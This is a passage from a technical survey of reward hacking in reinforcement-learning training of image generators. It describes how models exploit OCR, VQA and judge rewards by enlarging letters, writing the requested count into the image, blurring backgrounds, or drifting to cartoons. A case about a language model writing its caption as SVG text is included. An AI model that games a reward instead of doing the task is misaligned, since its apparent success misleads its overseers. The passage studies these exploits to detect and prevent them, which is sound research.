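Wang and colleagues distinguish this gradual loss of detail from collapse, in which the whole image breaks down. Their example of collapse comes from GDRO, not Flow-GRPO. With a loose constraint keeping the generator close to the base model (β = 6), GDRO reached an OCR accuracy of 0.85 after only 100 steps. The words still looked right, but the images were striped and of very poor quality. With β = 12, training took 300 steps to reach 0.87 and did not collapse.

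This can happen because GDRO's training objective widens the gap between the probabilities that the generator gives to high-reward and low-reward images. The gap can grow even while both probabilities fall, as long as the low-reward images lose probability faster. Wang and colleagues observed this, and image quality suffered as even the best images became less probable. They added a term to the objective to support the best image in each group. Without it, training collapsed in a similar way.

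In both cases the reward rises while the pictures get worse, and Wang and colleagues call both reward hacking. Large letters earn reward because they are easier to read, but nothing suggests that stripes help the OCR program. The stripes appear because the objective pushes the generator away from ordinary images and the OCR reward fails to stop it. The collapse into stripes is therefore evidence more about the training settings than about what an OCR reward favors. It is also easier to notice than large letters, since the stripes are visible in a single image.

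### Blurred backgrounds and noise

He and colleagues illustrate a different kind of damage with the prompt "A storefront with 'GARDO' written on it". After training with Flow-GRPO on an OCR reward, the generator produced noisy, unrealistic storefronts with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts, which a person can see in a single image. This damage is consistent with the drop in DeQA when Liu and colleagues trained without a penalty. Liu and colleagues' penalty prevented nearly all of that drop.

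The blur and the noise may have separate causes. A sharp street scene can contain other shop signs, posters and license plates. If the program compares the whole transcript with the five-letter target "GARDO", two stray characters lower the reward by 0.4. A blurred background contains nothing to transcribe, so blurring may raise the reward.

Noise has no such advantage, since any effect it has is to make letters harder to read. It is more likely to be the texture drift discussed for detector rewards, which doesn't lower the reward as long as the program can still read the sign. Researchers could test the explanation for blur by pasting the trained model's lettering onto the base model's sharp background and scoring the result. A lower score would mean that the blur had been raising the reward.

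### Many small copies of one letter

*Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reported repeated letters in generated images before Flow-GRPO existed. Its system, SIGIL, redraws a film poster's lettering one character at a time in another writing system, keeping the original style. The reward is the probability that an OCR model assigns to the intended character. When trained on this reward alone, the generator learned to fill the image with small copies of the same letter.

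Choi and colleagues do not explain why copies scored better than one large letter, but their evaluation suggests a reason. They shrank each finished image to 25 by 25 pixels before scoring it with another OCR model, because such models could not interpret larger characters. If the OCR model that supplied the reward had the same limitation, small letters would score better than one that filled the canvas. Several copies would also give the model more chances to recognize the letter.

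With FLUX.1-dev, by contrast, letters grew. In both cases the generator may have moved toward the size that the OCR program handled best. Text starts out too small for the program in a street scene and too large in an image of a single character.

Their remedy multiplies the reward by a penalty that depends on $n$, the number of characters the OCR model detects:

$$d(n) = e^{-(n-1)}$$

One character keeps the full reward, two keep 37% of it, and five keep less than 2%. A single letter recognized with probability 0.5 therefore earns more than two copies recognized with certainty.

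With the penalty in place, reinforcement learning raised English character accuracy from 0.45 to 0.72, Chinese from 0.40 to 0.75 and Korean from 0.22 to 0.66. A different OCR model measured these gains, so they do not depend on the quirks of the one used in training. But Choi and colleagues compare the full system with a version that had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty also relies on the OCR model it is meant to correct, so copies too faint for that model to detect would not add to the count.

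Anyone can see the repeated letters in a single image. The evidence for them is a short description of one system that draws single characters, so it doesn't show how often the exploit would appear in full scenes with whole phrases.

### Malformed but readable letters

Training FLUX.1-dev on an OCR reward made its letters better formed, even though OCR programs can read a damaged letter as the intended one. Zhu and colleagues got the same result with two other generators. All three results are based on the share of characters without structural flaws, as computed with TextPecker.

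| Generator and language | Base model | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, English | 67.1% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 67.2% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Image, English | 96.4% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 93.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |

The models still drew some malformed letters after training on the OCR reward, but fewer than the base models did. On this evidence, the malformed letters are an existing flaw that the reward only partly corrects, rather than an exploit that training produced.

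The TextPecker reward did better than the OCR reward by at most two percentage points. With Qwen-Image, its advantage was larger in Chinese (a malformed share of 2.7% versus 4.7%) than in English (0.8% versus 1.1%). Chinese characters have many strokes, and a text-recognition program can often identify a character that is missing one.

TextPecker both supplied the reward and measured the result, which could favor the generators trained on it. The size of the difference for SD3.5-M is also uncertain, because the main results give 94.0% for an OCR reward, while a separate comparison of reward components gives 90.7%. The values for the base model and the full TextPecker run are the same in both places. Even the lower OCR figure is far above the base model's 67.1%.

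A viewer who looks closely can see a malformed letter in a single image when the text is large. Malformed letters are harder to spot in small text, such as the lettering on a crowded menu. Only a count over many images can show whether they have become more or less common.

### Penalties for surplus text

Choi and colleagues' penalty works for single characters but not for words, because correctly spelled words can repeat a letter, as "speed" does. In their word-pairing score, Zhu and colleagues count misspellings within pairs and unpaired words as errors. They divide the errors by the number of words in the longer text and subtract the result from 1. If the requested text is "diamond sale" and the picture shows "diamond sale sale", one of three words is unpaired and the score is 0.67.

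Adding this pairing to an OCR reward on FLUX.1-dev raised the score from 0.602 to 0.644 and left the share of well-formed letters unchanged. This is modest evidence, because training now rewarded that score. The score also combines spelling, missing words and surplus words, so it does not show whether repetition decreased.

Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, designed a reward with two safeguards against surplus text. They trained NextFlow, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates an image as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine. Their reward has three parts:

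$$R = \text{Comp} + \text{Sim} - \text{Pen}$$

Comp, for completeness, gives credit for each requested word that appears in the transcript. The credit is the OCR program's confidence in the word, or the lowest confidence if the word appears more than once. If two copies of "sale" are read at 0.95 and 0.40, the credit is 0.40, so an extra copy can never raise this term. Sim measures how similar in spelling the best match is to each requested word, weighted by confidence. Pen compares the characters in the whole transcript with those in the requested text and subtracts up to 0.6 for a mismatch.

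The penalties differ a lot in strength. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts asks for a tennis racket with the phrase "game set match" repeated on its tape. If a picture shows the phrase twice, Zhu and colleagues' score falls to 0.5, because three of the six words have no match in the target text. Sun and colleagues' penalty is 0.6 × 12/36 = 0.2, out of a maximum reward of 2. The prompt asked for the repetition, so both rewards would penalize a correct picture unless the target text listed every copy.

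On CVTG-2K, a benchmark of scenes with several pieces of text, training raised NextFlow's word accuracy from 0.554 to 0.784. CLIPScore rose from 0.807 to 0.822, but this is only weak evidence that training preserved the rest of the requested scene, because CLIP also responds to words written in an image. Sun and colleagues tested variations of the training procedure but did not remove individual parts of the reward, so the safeguards' contribution is unknown.

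Weighting by confidence could also strengthen an older exploit, in which the generator enlarges the letters. The plain formula gives full marks to a small sign that the program transcribes correctly. With confidence weights, a larger and straighter version of the same sign may score higher, so training would keep rewarding larger letters after the spelling is right. Sun and colleagues do not report the size of the lettering.

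Their training procedure may protect the background because it concentrates updates on the tokens that most affect the reward, starting from the boxes around the text, whereas Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole image. Concentrating the updates raised word accuracy from 0.686 to 0.707 and left CLIPScore practically unchanged. A metric that rates only the background would better test whether the procedure protects it.

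### Rewards that check the shape of letters

TextPecker's full reward gives equal weight to the word-pairing score and to a score for the shape of the letters. The shape score is

$$S_Q = 1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P}$$

with a minimum of 0, where $N_a$ is the number of malformed characters and $N_P$ the number of all characters in the picture. Two malformed characters out of 20 lower this score to 0.5, and four lower it to 0. Zhu and colleagues chose the factor of 5 because good generators make such errors rarely, but the errors stand out when they occur. Once a fifth of the characters are malformed, further damage has no effect on this term.

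Most of the improvement came from changing the program that reads the text. On FLUX.1-dev, replacing PP-OCRv5 with TextPecker while keeping the word pairing raised the share of well-formed characters from 97.6% to 98.4%, and adding the shape score raised it to 98.8%. TextPecker marks malformed characters in its transcript, so they count as errors when the words are compared, even without the shape score.

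TextPecker's reward did not improve every result. On CVTG-2K, SD3.5-M had a lower word-pairing score after training on TextPecker's reward than after training on the OCR reward (0.593 against 0.671), although its word accuracy on the benchmark's own measure was higher (0.596 against 0.513). Zhu and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that OCR-based metrics score malformed text too highly. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the two trained models had almost the same share of well-formed characters, 94.3% and 94.4%. Another possibility is surplus words, which the pairing score penalizes and a word-accuracy metric may not. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the pairing score was also lower with TextPecker's reward in a second set of runs with a different training setup (0.587 against 0.621).

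Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training only on text rewards, including their own, degrades aesthetics and image quality. In the second set of runs, they therefore gave 10% of the weight to PickScore and 20% to an aesthetic score. FLUX.1-dev still did better on text with TextPecker's reward than with the OCR reward, scoring 0.762 against 0.739 for word pairing. The result tables for these runs contain only text scores, so they do not show how much aesthetics and image quality recovered.

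*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to check each image for eight defects at three levels. At the image level, it checks for missing text and badly misshapen characters. At the word and character levels, it checks for missing, added and replaced words or characters. The reward is the share of the eight checks that find no defect.

Each check either passes or fails, so once one has failed, more errors of the same kind do not lower the reward. If a sign reads "diamond sale" with one extra "sale", the reward is 7/8, or 0.875. With ten extra copies it is still 0.875, whereas Zhu and colleagues' pairing score would fall to 0.17. The checks do not cover the size of the letters or the scene around them.

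Cui and colleagues report no such exploits, but their training changed the generators much less than the runs described above. On FLUX.1-dev, the similarity between the transcript and the requested text rose from 0.577 to 0.608, where 1 is a perfect match. ImageReward fell slightly from 0.744 to 0.724, and HPSv3 rose from 11.84 to 11.88. These nearly flat quality scores are weak evidence that the reward resists hacking, because the small gain in text accuracy may mean that training put little optimization pressure on the checker. A comparison with a plain OCR reward at the same text accuracy would be more informative, but Cui and colleagues do not include one.

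The ablations removed one level of checks at a time. On FLUX.1-dev, each removal eliminated most of the gain, and without the character checks the similarity fell to 0.572, slightly below that of the untrained model. On Z-Image-Turbo, a stronger generator, removing the word checks raised the similarity from 0.889 to 0.900. The value of each level therefore seems to depend on the generator, or the differences are small enough to be noise.

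### Comparison with reference images

None of these redesigned text rewards checks whether the diamonds are still in the store window. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the generator's images with good reference images made for the same prompt. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3 and used Qwen-Image to make eight reference images per prompt.

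Their method, Adv-GRPO, is best known for a reward model that keeps learning during training. The reward model learns to score reference images high and the generator's images low, while the generator learns to raise its score. If the generator begins to oversaturate colors, for example, the reward model can learn that oversaturation is a sign of a generated image and lower the score. For preference rewards such as PickScore, this retraining starts when the generator's images score higher on average than the references, which Mao and colleagues treat as a sign of hacking.

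They do not retrain the OCR reward, because it follows fixed rules. Instead they combine it with the similarity between the generated image $x_g$ and a reference image $x_r$, as measured by CLIP:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g, x_r)$$

An image of a window covered in giant letters now loses reward if it looks less like the reference, even when the OCR program reads every character. Of the redesigns described here, this one responds most directly to enlarged text and missing content. In a comparison, people preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics 85.3% of the time, and Mao and colleagues describe the OCR scores as comparable.

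Part of that preference may come from imitating a better generator. Qwen-Image is stronger than Stable Diffusion 3, so moving toward its pictures could improve the results even if Flow-GRPO had caused no reward hacking. Training on the CLIP similarity alone would help separate the two effects.

The references could also make the generator's pictures less varied. A correct picture with an unusual composition may lose reward because it looks unlike the references. The human raters compared pictures on aesthetics, prompt alignment and quality, none of which would show that different seeds had begun to give similar pictures.

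## Training runs on question-answering rewards

A question-answering reward can cover parts of a picture that detectors and text readers don't. To keep the diamonds in the jewelry store window, a researcher only has to add a question about them. But the reward omits anything the questions don't mention, and a generator may learn to get a "yes" without drawing what the prompt describes.

### How answers become a reward

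Jiang and colleagues used two forms of VQA reward to train Janus-Pro. In one, GPT-4o mini lists the objects in the prompt with their attributes, and each becomes a short question. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the questions are "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?". GIT, a vision-language model from 2022, assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no" for each of the $K$ questions, and the reward is the average

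$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{p_{\text{yes},i}}{p_{\text{yes},i}+p_{\text{no},i}}$$

In the other form, ORM gets the whole prompt as one question, and the reward is the same ratio for that single answer.

The two forms can differ a lot when the prompt describes a relation. The table gives invented scores for "a red dog to the left of a yellow cat".

| Picture | "a red dog?" | "a yellow cat?" | Average | Whole prompt |
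|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red dog to the left of a yellow cat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The same animals with sides swapped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Three red dogs to the left of a yellow cat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deeper red dog to the left of a paler cat | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Neither short question mentions the sides, so the swapped picture gets the same average as the correct one. Suppose the researcher adds a question about position, and the correct picture scores 0.90 on it and the swapped one 0.20. The averages become 0.87 and 0.63. The two extra dogs still won't lower the score until someone adds a question about how many dogs there are. Because the questions come from the prompt, they also leave out what prompt writers take for granted, such as a dog having four legs.

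The whole-prompt question covers everything in the prompt, but its single score doesn't show which parts affected the answer. The question can also miss flaws that the prompt doesn't mention. ORM often gives the clean and flawed images in a pair the same score, which suggests this happens.

The last row shows a weakness of averaging. The reward rises from 0.85 to 0.87 although the cat has become less yellow, because the gain on the dog outweighs the loss. Most people would call the dog red at both 0.90 and 0.99, so the reward increases for a difference they don't need. GenEval's color rule only checks which color name fits best, so it doesn't reward the extra redness. A VQA reward could therefore push a generator toward exaggerated attributes, but this is a prediction from the formula, not an observed exploit.

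### The rewards in T2I-R1

Training can improve a property that the reward questions don't cover. GIT's questions do not cover positions, yet training on GIT alone raised Janus-Pro's position score on T2I-CompBench to 0.297, almost as high as training on Grounding DINO, which does check positions. A picture can only have the right layout if both objects are in it, and GIT's questions reward including both. The plan the model wrote before drawing may also have helped.

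Jiang and colleagues' final reward averages HPS, Grounding DINO and GIT. They argue that combining several rewards keeps the generator from exploiting any one of them. The table compares this mixture with some of the alternatives they tried. The last column shows the students' ranking by visual appeal, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training reward | Colors | Positions | Complex prompts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
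| None (base model) | 0.636 | 0.206 | 0.356 | – |
| GIT | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.405 | 0.22 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.330 | 0.396 | 1.78 (possibly Grounding DINO's score) |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.821 | 0.319 | 0.401 | 1.94 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + GIT | 0.813 | 0.338 | 0.399 | 2.06 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.280 | 0.392 | – |

Training with GIT as the only reward gave the highest score on complex prompts and by far the lowest ranking for appeal. One would expect this pattern from reward hacking, but T2I-CompBench would not reveal it. The benchmark scores colors, shapes and textures with BLIP, another model that answers questions such as "a red dog?", so for these attributes the test closely resembles the reward.

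But the students did not rank any images from the base model, so their ranking doesn't show whether training made the pictures worse. It shows only that the GIT run produced less appealing pictures than three other trained models. Jiang and colleagues also don't describe what was wrong with the GIT run's pictures. The pictures might have been blurry, garish or merely plain, so the result does not identify an exploit.

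The gap between 0.22 and 2.06 is also weaker evidence for mixing rewards than it appears. HPS with Grounding DINO scored 1.94 without any VQA reward, so adding GIT made little difference to appeal. Adding ORM to the three-part mixture lowered all six T2I-CompBench scores, including the three in the table.

A plain average also gives the scores very unequal influence. In one of Hong and colleagues' image pairs, the HPS scores differed by only 0.0015. If GIT's scores for the same two images differed by 0.10, GIT would outweigh HPS by more than sixty to one.

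In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe Multi-GRPO, which avoids this. It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then adds the advantages with chosen weights. With equal weights, HPS would have about as much influence as GIT. That could protect the look of the images, but it would also magnify tiny differences in HPS, which may be what makes colors oversaturated.

### Writing the answer into the picture

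The best-documented exploit of a vision-language reward predates Flow-GRPO. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that, like Flow-GRPO, treats each denoising step as a decision. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write something like that number on the image instead of drawing that many animals. In the paper's example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

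Their reward did not use the probability of "yes". A vision-language model called LLaVA described each image in a sentence, and a program compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore recall. This measure represents words as vectors, finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt, and averages the similarities:

$$r = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\ \max_{y_j \in y}\ \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

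Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the description. Recall does not penalize extra words in the description. If the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes the image as "eight turtles under the words six turtles", both words of the prompt have a close match and the reward is high.

The writing could therefore have raised the reward even if LLaVA counted eight turtles correctly, as long as LLaVA also quoted the text. Black and colleagues instead explain the exploit as a typographic attack, in which written words mislead a vision model about what a picture shows. They do not print LLaVA's descriptions of these images, which would show whether it mistook the writing for a count or just repeated it.

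Many newer VQA rewards may be harder to exploit with text written in the image than the DDPO reward was. If the question is "Does this image show six turtles?", the exploit works only if the VQA model answers "yes" to a picture of eight, not if it merely quotes the text. Scoring the description on precision as well as recall, so that surplus words lowered the score, would also have made the DDPO exploit less effective.

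Anyone who knows the prompt can see this exploit in a single picture. Black and colleagues give an example but no rate or held-out metric, so how common it became is unknown. They did have a held-out metric when they trained on ImageReward with the prompt "four wolves in the park", where the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. For the counting run, text-recognition software could have measured the share of pictures with writing before and after training. Painting over the words and scoring the pictures again would have shown how much of the reward depended on them.

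The training runs used no KL penalty, and the main results came from the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, chosen by eye. A penalty might have suppressed text in the images, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was poor at lettering and would rarely have produced a legible "six turtles". A penalty might be less effective for generators such as FLUX.1-dev, which render text much better, if they also add captions more often without being asked.

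#### Cartoons in the same study

Black and colleagues also used the LLaVA reward for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" and "a bear washing dishes". The pictures matched the prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artwork, although the reward did not specify that style.

They offer two explanations for the cartoon style. Most pictures of animals doing household chores in the generator's original training data may have been cartoons, so a generator that learns to draw the scene also picks up the style. Alternatively, simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to describe. The style would be an exploit only if the second explanation is right. Scoring photographs and cartoons of the same scenes with LLaVA would help distinguish the two.

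A viewer could easily miss this drift toward cartoons in a single picture, since a cartoon is a reasonable way to show a dolphin on a bicycle, but it becomes obvious when almost every picture is a cartoon.

#### Text in vector graphics

Writing the prompt into a picture is much easier in vector graphics, where the generator produces drawing instructions instead of pixels. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write SVG code from captions. SVG, a common format for icons and logos, has an element that displays text, so one line of code can put the whole prompt on the canvas, correctly spelled.

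The paper describes two rewards for this task: the CLIP similarity between caption and image, and a vision-language model's judgment. However, an appendix attributes the reward to the vision-language model alone. Either reward could favor an image with the caption written in it. Training lasted 1,000 steps, with 16 images per caption and no KL penalty.

Rodriguez and colleagues justify leaving out the penalty with an experiment on a different task, reproducing a given image as SVG code. Removing the penalty helped there, and they suggest that the reward already constrains the output. That is plausible when a program can compare the drawing with a target image, because unrequested text would make the two differ. A caption provides no target image, so the argument does not apply to drawing from text.

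The evaluation has a similar gap. It uses CLIP similarity and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger relative of the 7-billion-parameter model that supplied the reward. A drawing that spelled out its caption could score well on both, so high scores are weak evidence that the trained model drew the scene.

With SVG, a simple defense is to delete all text elements before rendering and scoring the picture. The generator could still build letters out of lines, but this takes far more code. Deleting text would also remove the lettering from a stop sign that the prompt asked for. In ordinary images, the text is part of the pixels, so a program would first have to find it and cover it.

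### Whether larger judges resist hacking

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that a larger judge should leave generators fewer mistakes to exploit. They built judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and claim that the largest ones resist reward hacking.

Each judge sees a new image and a reference image for the same prompt and answers whether the new one is better. The reward is the probability of "yes". To get strong references, the generator produces up to 16 images per prompt before training, and the judge picks the best through pairwise comparisons. The instructions mention objects, text, style and setting.

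Wu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 with each judge. Human evaluators then checked whether the images contained the main elements of 240 prompts. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on more than 4,000 image pairs from public preference datasets, which differ from the judge's training data.

| Judge | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs (%) | Alignment, FLUX.1-dev | Alignment, Seedream 3.0 |
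|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges clearly led to better results for Seedream 3.0. For FLUX.1-dev, the 1B judge already produced more than half of the total gain, and the differences among the other four judges are small for a test with 240 prompts. These human scores are better evidence of improved content than another model's scores would be.

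These results don't show whether the generators hacked the reward, though. Both generators scored higher with the 1B judge than with no judge, so even the smallest judge did not make the images worse on this measure. The evaluators also checked only content, so garish colors, malformed limbs or repetitive pictures could have become more common without lowering the alignment score.

The claim about hacking is based on how much the rewards varied late in training. The variance stayed large with the 26B judge but nearly disappeared with small judges. Wu and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the generator had settled on uniform images with high rewards.

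Reward variance is a poor measure of how varied the images are. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, so its standard deviation can reach 0.5 at a mean of 0.5 but only 0.14 at a mean of 0.98. As the generator beats its references more often, the variance must eventually shrink, whether the generator is making better images or using an exploit.

The judge's strictness also affects how widely the scores spread. Suppose a lenient judge gives four images 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.998, while a strict one gives the same images 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. Both judges rank the images in the same order, but the standard deviation is about 0.02 for the lenient judge and 0.23 for the strict one. Larger judges may simply have been stricter.

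Wu and colleagues also compute the variance over windows of 1,000 training steps, which mix many prompts. Easy and hard prompts can produce very different rewards even if each prompt always produces the same image. To detect a loss of variety, they would have to compare images from different seeds for one prompt, for example with the Vendi score that Jiang and colleagues used.

There is better evidence against one exploit, writing the requested number in the image instead of drawing that many objects. Training with *RewardDance* raised the GenEval counting score from 0.74 to 0.83 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.67 to 0.88 for Seedream 3.0. GenEval's detector counts objects, so writing "six" above eight turtles would not raise the score. The generators probably learned to draw the right number more often.

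Using a larger judge might not be enough to stop written answers from raising the score. Larger vision-language models are usually better at reading, so they could decipher "sixx ttutttas" more easily than small ones, but they would also need to ignore the writing when counting. Researchers could test this without training a generator by adding a written number to pictures with the wrong count and scoring them with judges of different sizes.

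The training method also limits how far the results generalize. Wu and colleagues used ReFL, which sends the judge's gradient (the direction of change that would raise its score fastest) back through the generator, while Flow-GRPO uses only the judge's scores. A judge could be easy to exploit with one method and fairly robust to the other.

### Exploits without measurements

Besides the written numbers, three more exploits appeared in other training runs. Hong and colleagues' ORM run produced simpler scenes and duplicated objects, and Wang, Li and colleagues' run with UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark images. Only the ORM run was part of an experiment that compared several types of reward on the same generator and prompts. The evidence for all four exploits is mainly example images, with no count of how often they occur.

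Ping and colleagues' runs on GenEval 2 have the opposite gap, since their quality scores declined but don't show what changed in the images. Researchers could connect the decline to a specific exploit by comparing images from the checkpoint with the best quality scores to images from the end of training, using the same prompts and seeds.

Three other possible problems are inferred only from how the rewards work: errors in properties that no question covers, exaggerated attributes, and structural artifacts that the judge misses. ORM's ties support the last, but a tie doesn't reward the generator for producing more artifacts. The GIT run is a mild counterexample to the first, since positions improved without a question about them. A direct test would train two copies of a generator on the same prompts, with the position questions removed for one, and have people check the positions in both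 copies' images.

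## What human viewers notice and what only many images reveal

Most of the evidence for the exploits described so far comes from example images and automatic scores, and neither establishes what a person would notice. A printed example may be the worst of thousands of images, and an automatic score may barely change even when the images change in a way people dislike. A few research groups have asked people to compare images from tuned and untuned generators, but mostly for text rendering and preference rewards, and less for counting and positions.

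### A vote among four models

Wang and colleagues ran a user study on the text-rendering versions of FLUX.1-dev. They sent 21 people 20 randomly chosen sets of four images: one from the base model, one from a model trained with GDRO, and two from Flow-GRPO at different stages of training. The raters picked a winner in each set for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. They could declare a tie, but only among the three trained models. The published percentages fit 420 votes on each question, or 21 people times 20 sets.

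| Model (OCR accuracy) | Quality | Match with prompt | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base model (0.58) | 33.10% | 26.67% | 1.90% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 33.81% | 33.10% | 5.48% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 17.86% | 16.90% | 3.81% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 8.09% | 9.52% | 6.19% |
| Tie among the trained models | 7.14% | 13.81% | 82.62% |

People preferred the base model's image quality four times as often as that of the Flow-GRPO model with the highest reward. This is evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense, where the trained model is worse than the one it started from.

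The votes on matching the prompt are more surprising. The base model often misspells the words the prompt asks for, yet it won 26.67% of these votes, against 9.52% for the model with an OCR accuracy of 0.95. The raters evidently minded a missing map or missing diamonds more than a misspelled sign. But they also had a separate question about text, so they may have ignored spelling when judging how well an image matched the prompt.

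Wang and colleagues conclude from the 82.62% tie rate that the three trained models spell almost equally well, although the OCR program scores them differently. The votes are compatible with that conclusion but don't test it well. If every error were a complete failure, the models that scored 0.87 would each fail on two or three of the 20 prompts, and the model that scored 0.95 would fail on one. Raters would then have found ties in most sets even if the OCR program had been right every time.

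The percentages also look more precise than they are, because all 21 people judged the same 20 sets. A split of 139 to 34 on quality would be practically impossible by chance if the votes were independent. But if everyone had agreed on every set, the votes would represent about seven sets for the base model and two for the Flow-GRPO model, and nine coin tosses give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The actual probability is somewhere between these two cases. Chance is a less likely explanation because Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell as its reward rose.

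### The automatic judge on the same models

UnifiedReward's scores moved in the same direction as the raters' votes, but only slightly. Between the base model and the most heavily trained one, coherence fell from 3.76 to 3.71 and style fell by 0.20 points.

A small change in an average does not prove that the judge missed the damage. If one model scored 3.76 and another 3.71 on every prompt, the second would lose every comparison. Vote shares make small, consistent differences look larger than averages do. A fair comparison of the judge with the raters would require counting how often UnifiedReward scored each model's image highest within a set, but Wang and colleagues do not report this count.

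On the GenEval models, UnifiedReward's alignment score even rose as the images turned into flat drawings. No human vote exists for those models.

Wang and colleagues tried to combine reward and quality in one number, the corrected score. For text rendering, they average UnifiedReward's three scores, subtract 3, multiply by the OCR accuracy and add 0.2. This assumes that UnifiedReward's scores fall when people would object to an image, and that an image averaging 3 has no value, however accurate its text, because the product is then zero.

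| Model | Corrected score | Share of quality votes |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base model | 0.449 | 33.10% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 0.570 | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 0.548 | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 0.481 | 8.09% |

(The printed UnifiedReward scores give 0.565 for GDRO, not 0.570, which leaves the order unchanged.)

The most heavily hacked model has a higher corrected score than the base model, but the raters placed it far below the base model on both quality and match with the prompt. The score's order depends on the constant, and the base model would have come out ahead if Wang and colleagues had subtracted 3.1 instead of 3. Neither order is simply wrong, because the corrected score also rewards correct spelling, and the base model spells badly. Nobody asked the raters which picture they would keep overall, so the study can't determine how much quality people would give up for correct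 words. Wang and colleagues say that the score follows the trend of reward hacking but doesn't measure its degree.

### Comparisons by experts

Mao and colleagues had 12 experts compare pairs of images. The experts first reviewed reference examples and agreed on criteria. They then picked the better image in each pair for aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality. Quality covered fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from artifacts.

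Their comparison of Flow-GRPO with its base model, Stable Diffusion 3, is the most relevant to reward hacking. Raters preferred the base model's images on quality when Flow-GRPO was trained with PickScore as the reward, and on both aesthetics and quality when it was trained with the OCR reward. In Wang and colleagues' vote, which used a different generator and different raters, people also found that training on text recognition had made the images worse.

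The PickScore result conflicts with the automatic metrics in *Flow-GRPO*. When Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore without a KL penalty, DeQA rose from 4.07 to 4.16 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 6.15, so they concluded that image quality had not declined. The conflict may come from the teams' different generators and settings, or from the experts penalizing broken structure, which DeQA hardly detects. In Hong and colleagues' paired-image test, DeQA was no better than chance at telling clean images from flawed ones.

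Mao and colleagues' own method, Adv-GRPO, won most of its comparisons. In some of them, the reward came from a small classifier trained on features from DINO, an image-recognition network, to distinguish reference images from generated ones.

| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Opponent | Question | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
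| OCR | Stable Diffusion 3 | Match with prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The paper highlights these comparisons, but it also reports that its method still lost some quality to Stable Diffusion 3 under PickScore, and some aesthetics under the OCR reward. So even a reward that keeps learning during training, or one that compares outputs with good reference images, did not remove every loss that experts could see.

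The paper is careless about details. The 70.0% is a result for aesthetics in the introduction but for quality in the abstract and results section. The main text gives a total of 12,000 judgments, which fits 12 experts, 100 prompts and 10 comparisons, but the appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, or 300 judgments. The larger count fits the results better, because 300 votes can't produce a win rate of 72.4%. With 217 votes the rate would be 72.3%, and with 218 it would be 72.7%. Even with 300 votes, 70.0% would have a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points, so the preference is not in doubt.

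The evaluation of data-regularized diffusion RL (DDRL), a training method that keeps the generator close to a set of real data, involved a comparable number of human judgments. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues report 10,000 human evaluations and over a million GPU hours of experiments for DDRL. They give no win rates and do not describe what the raters saw or were asked, so the count does not show what people noticed. The survey is also not fully reliable on such details, since they describe GDRO's corrected score as a form of importance sampling, which is unrelated to the formula in *GDRO*.

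### One style from every seed

The raters in Wang et al. and the experts in Mao et al. judged one image per model for each prompt, and this kind of comparison cannot reveal that a generator has begun to repeat itself.

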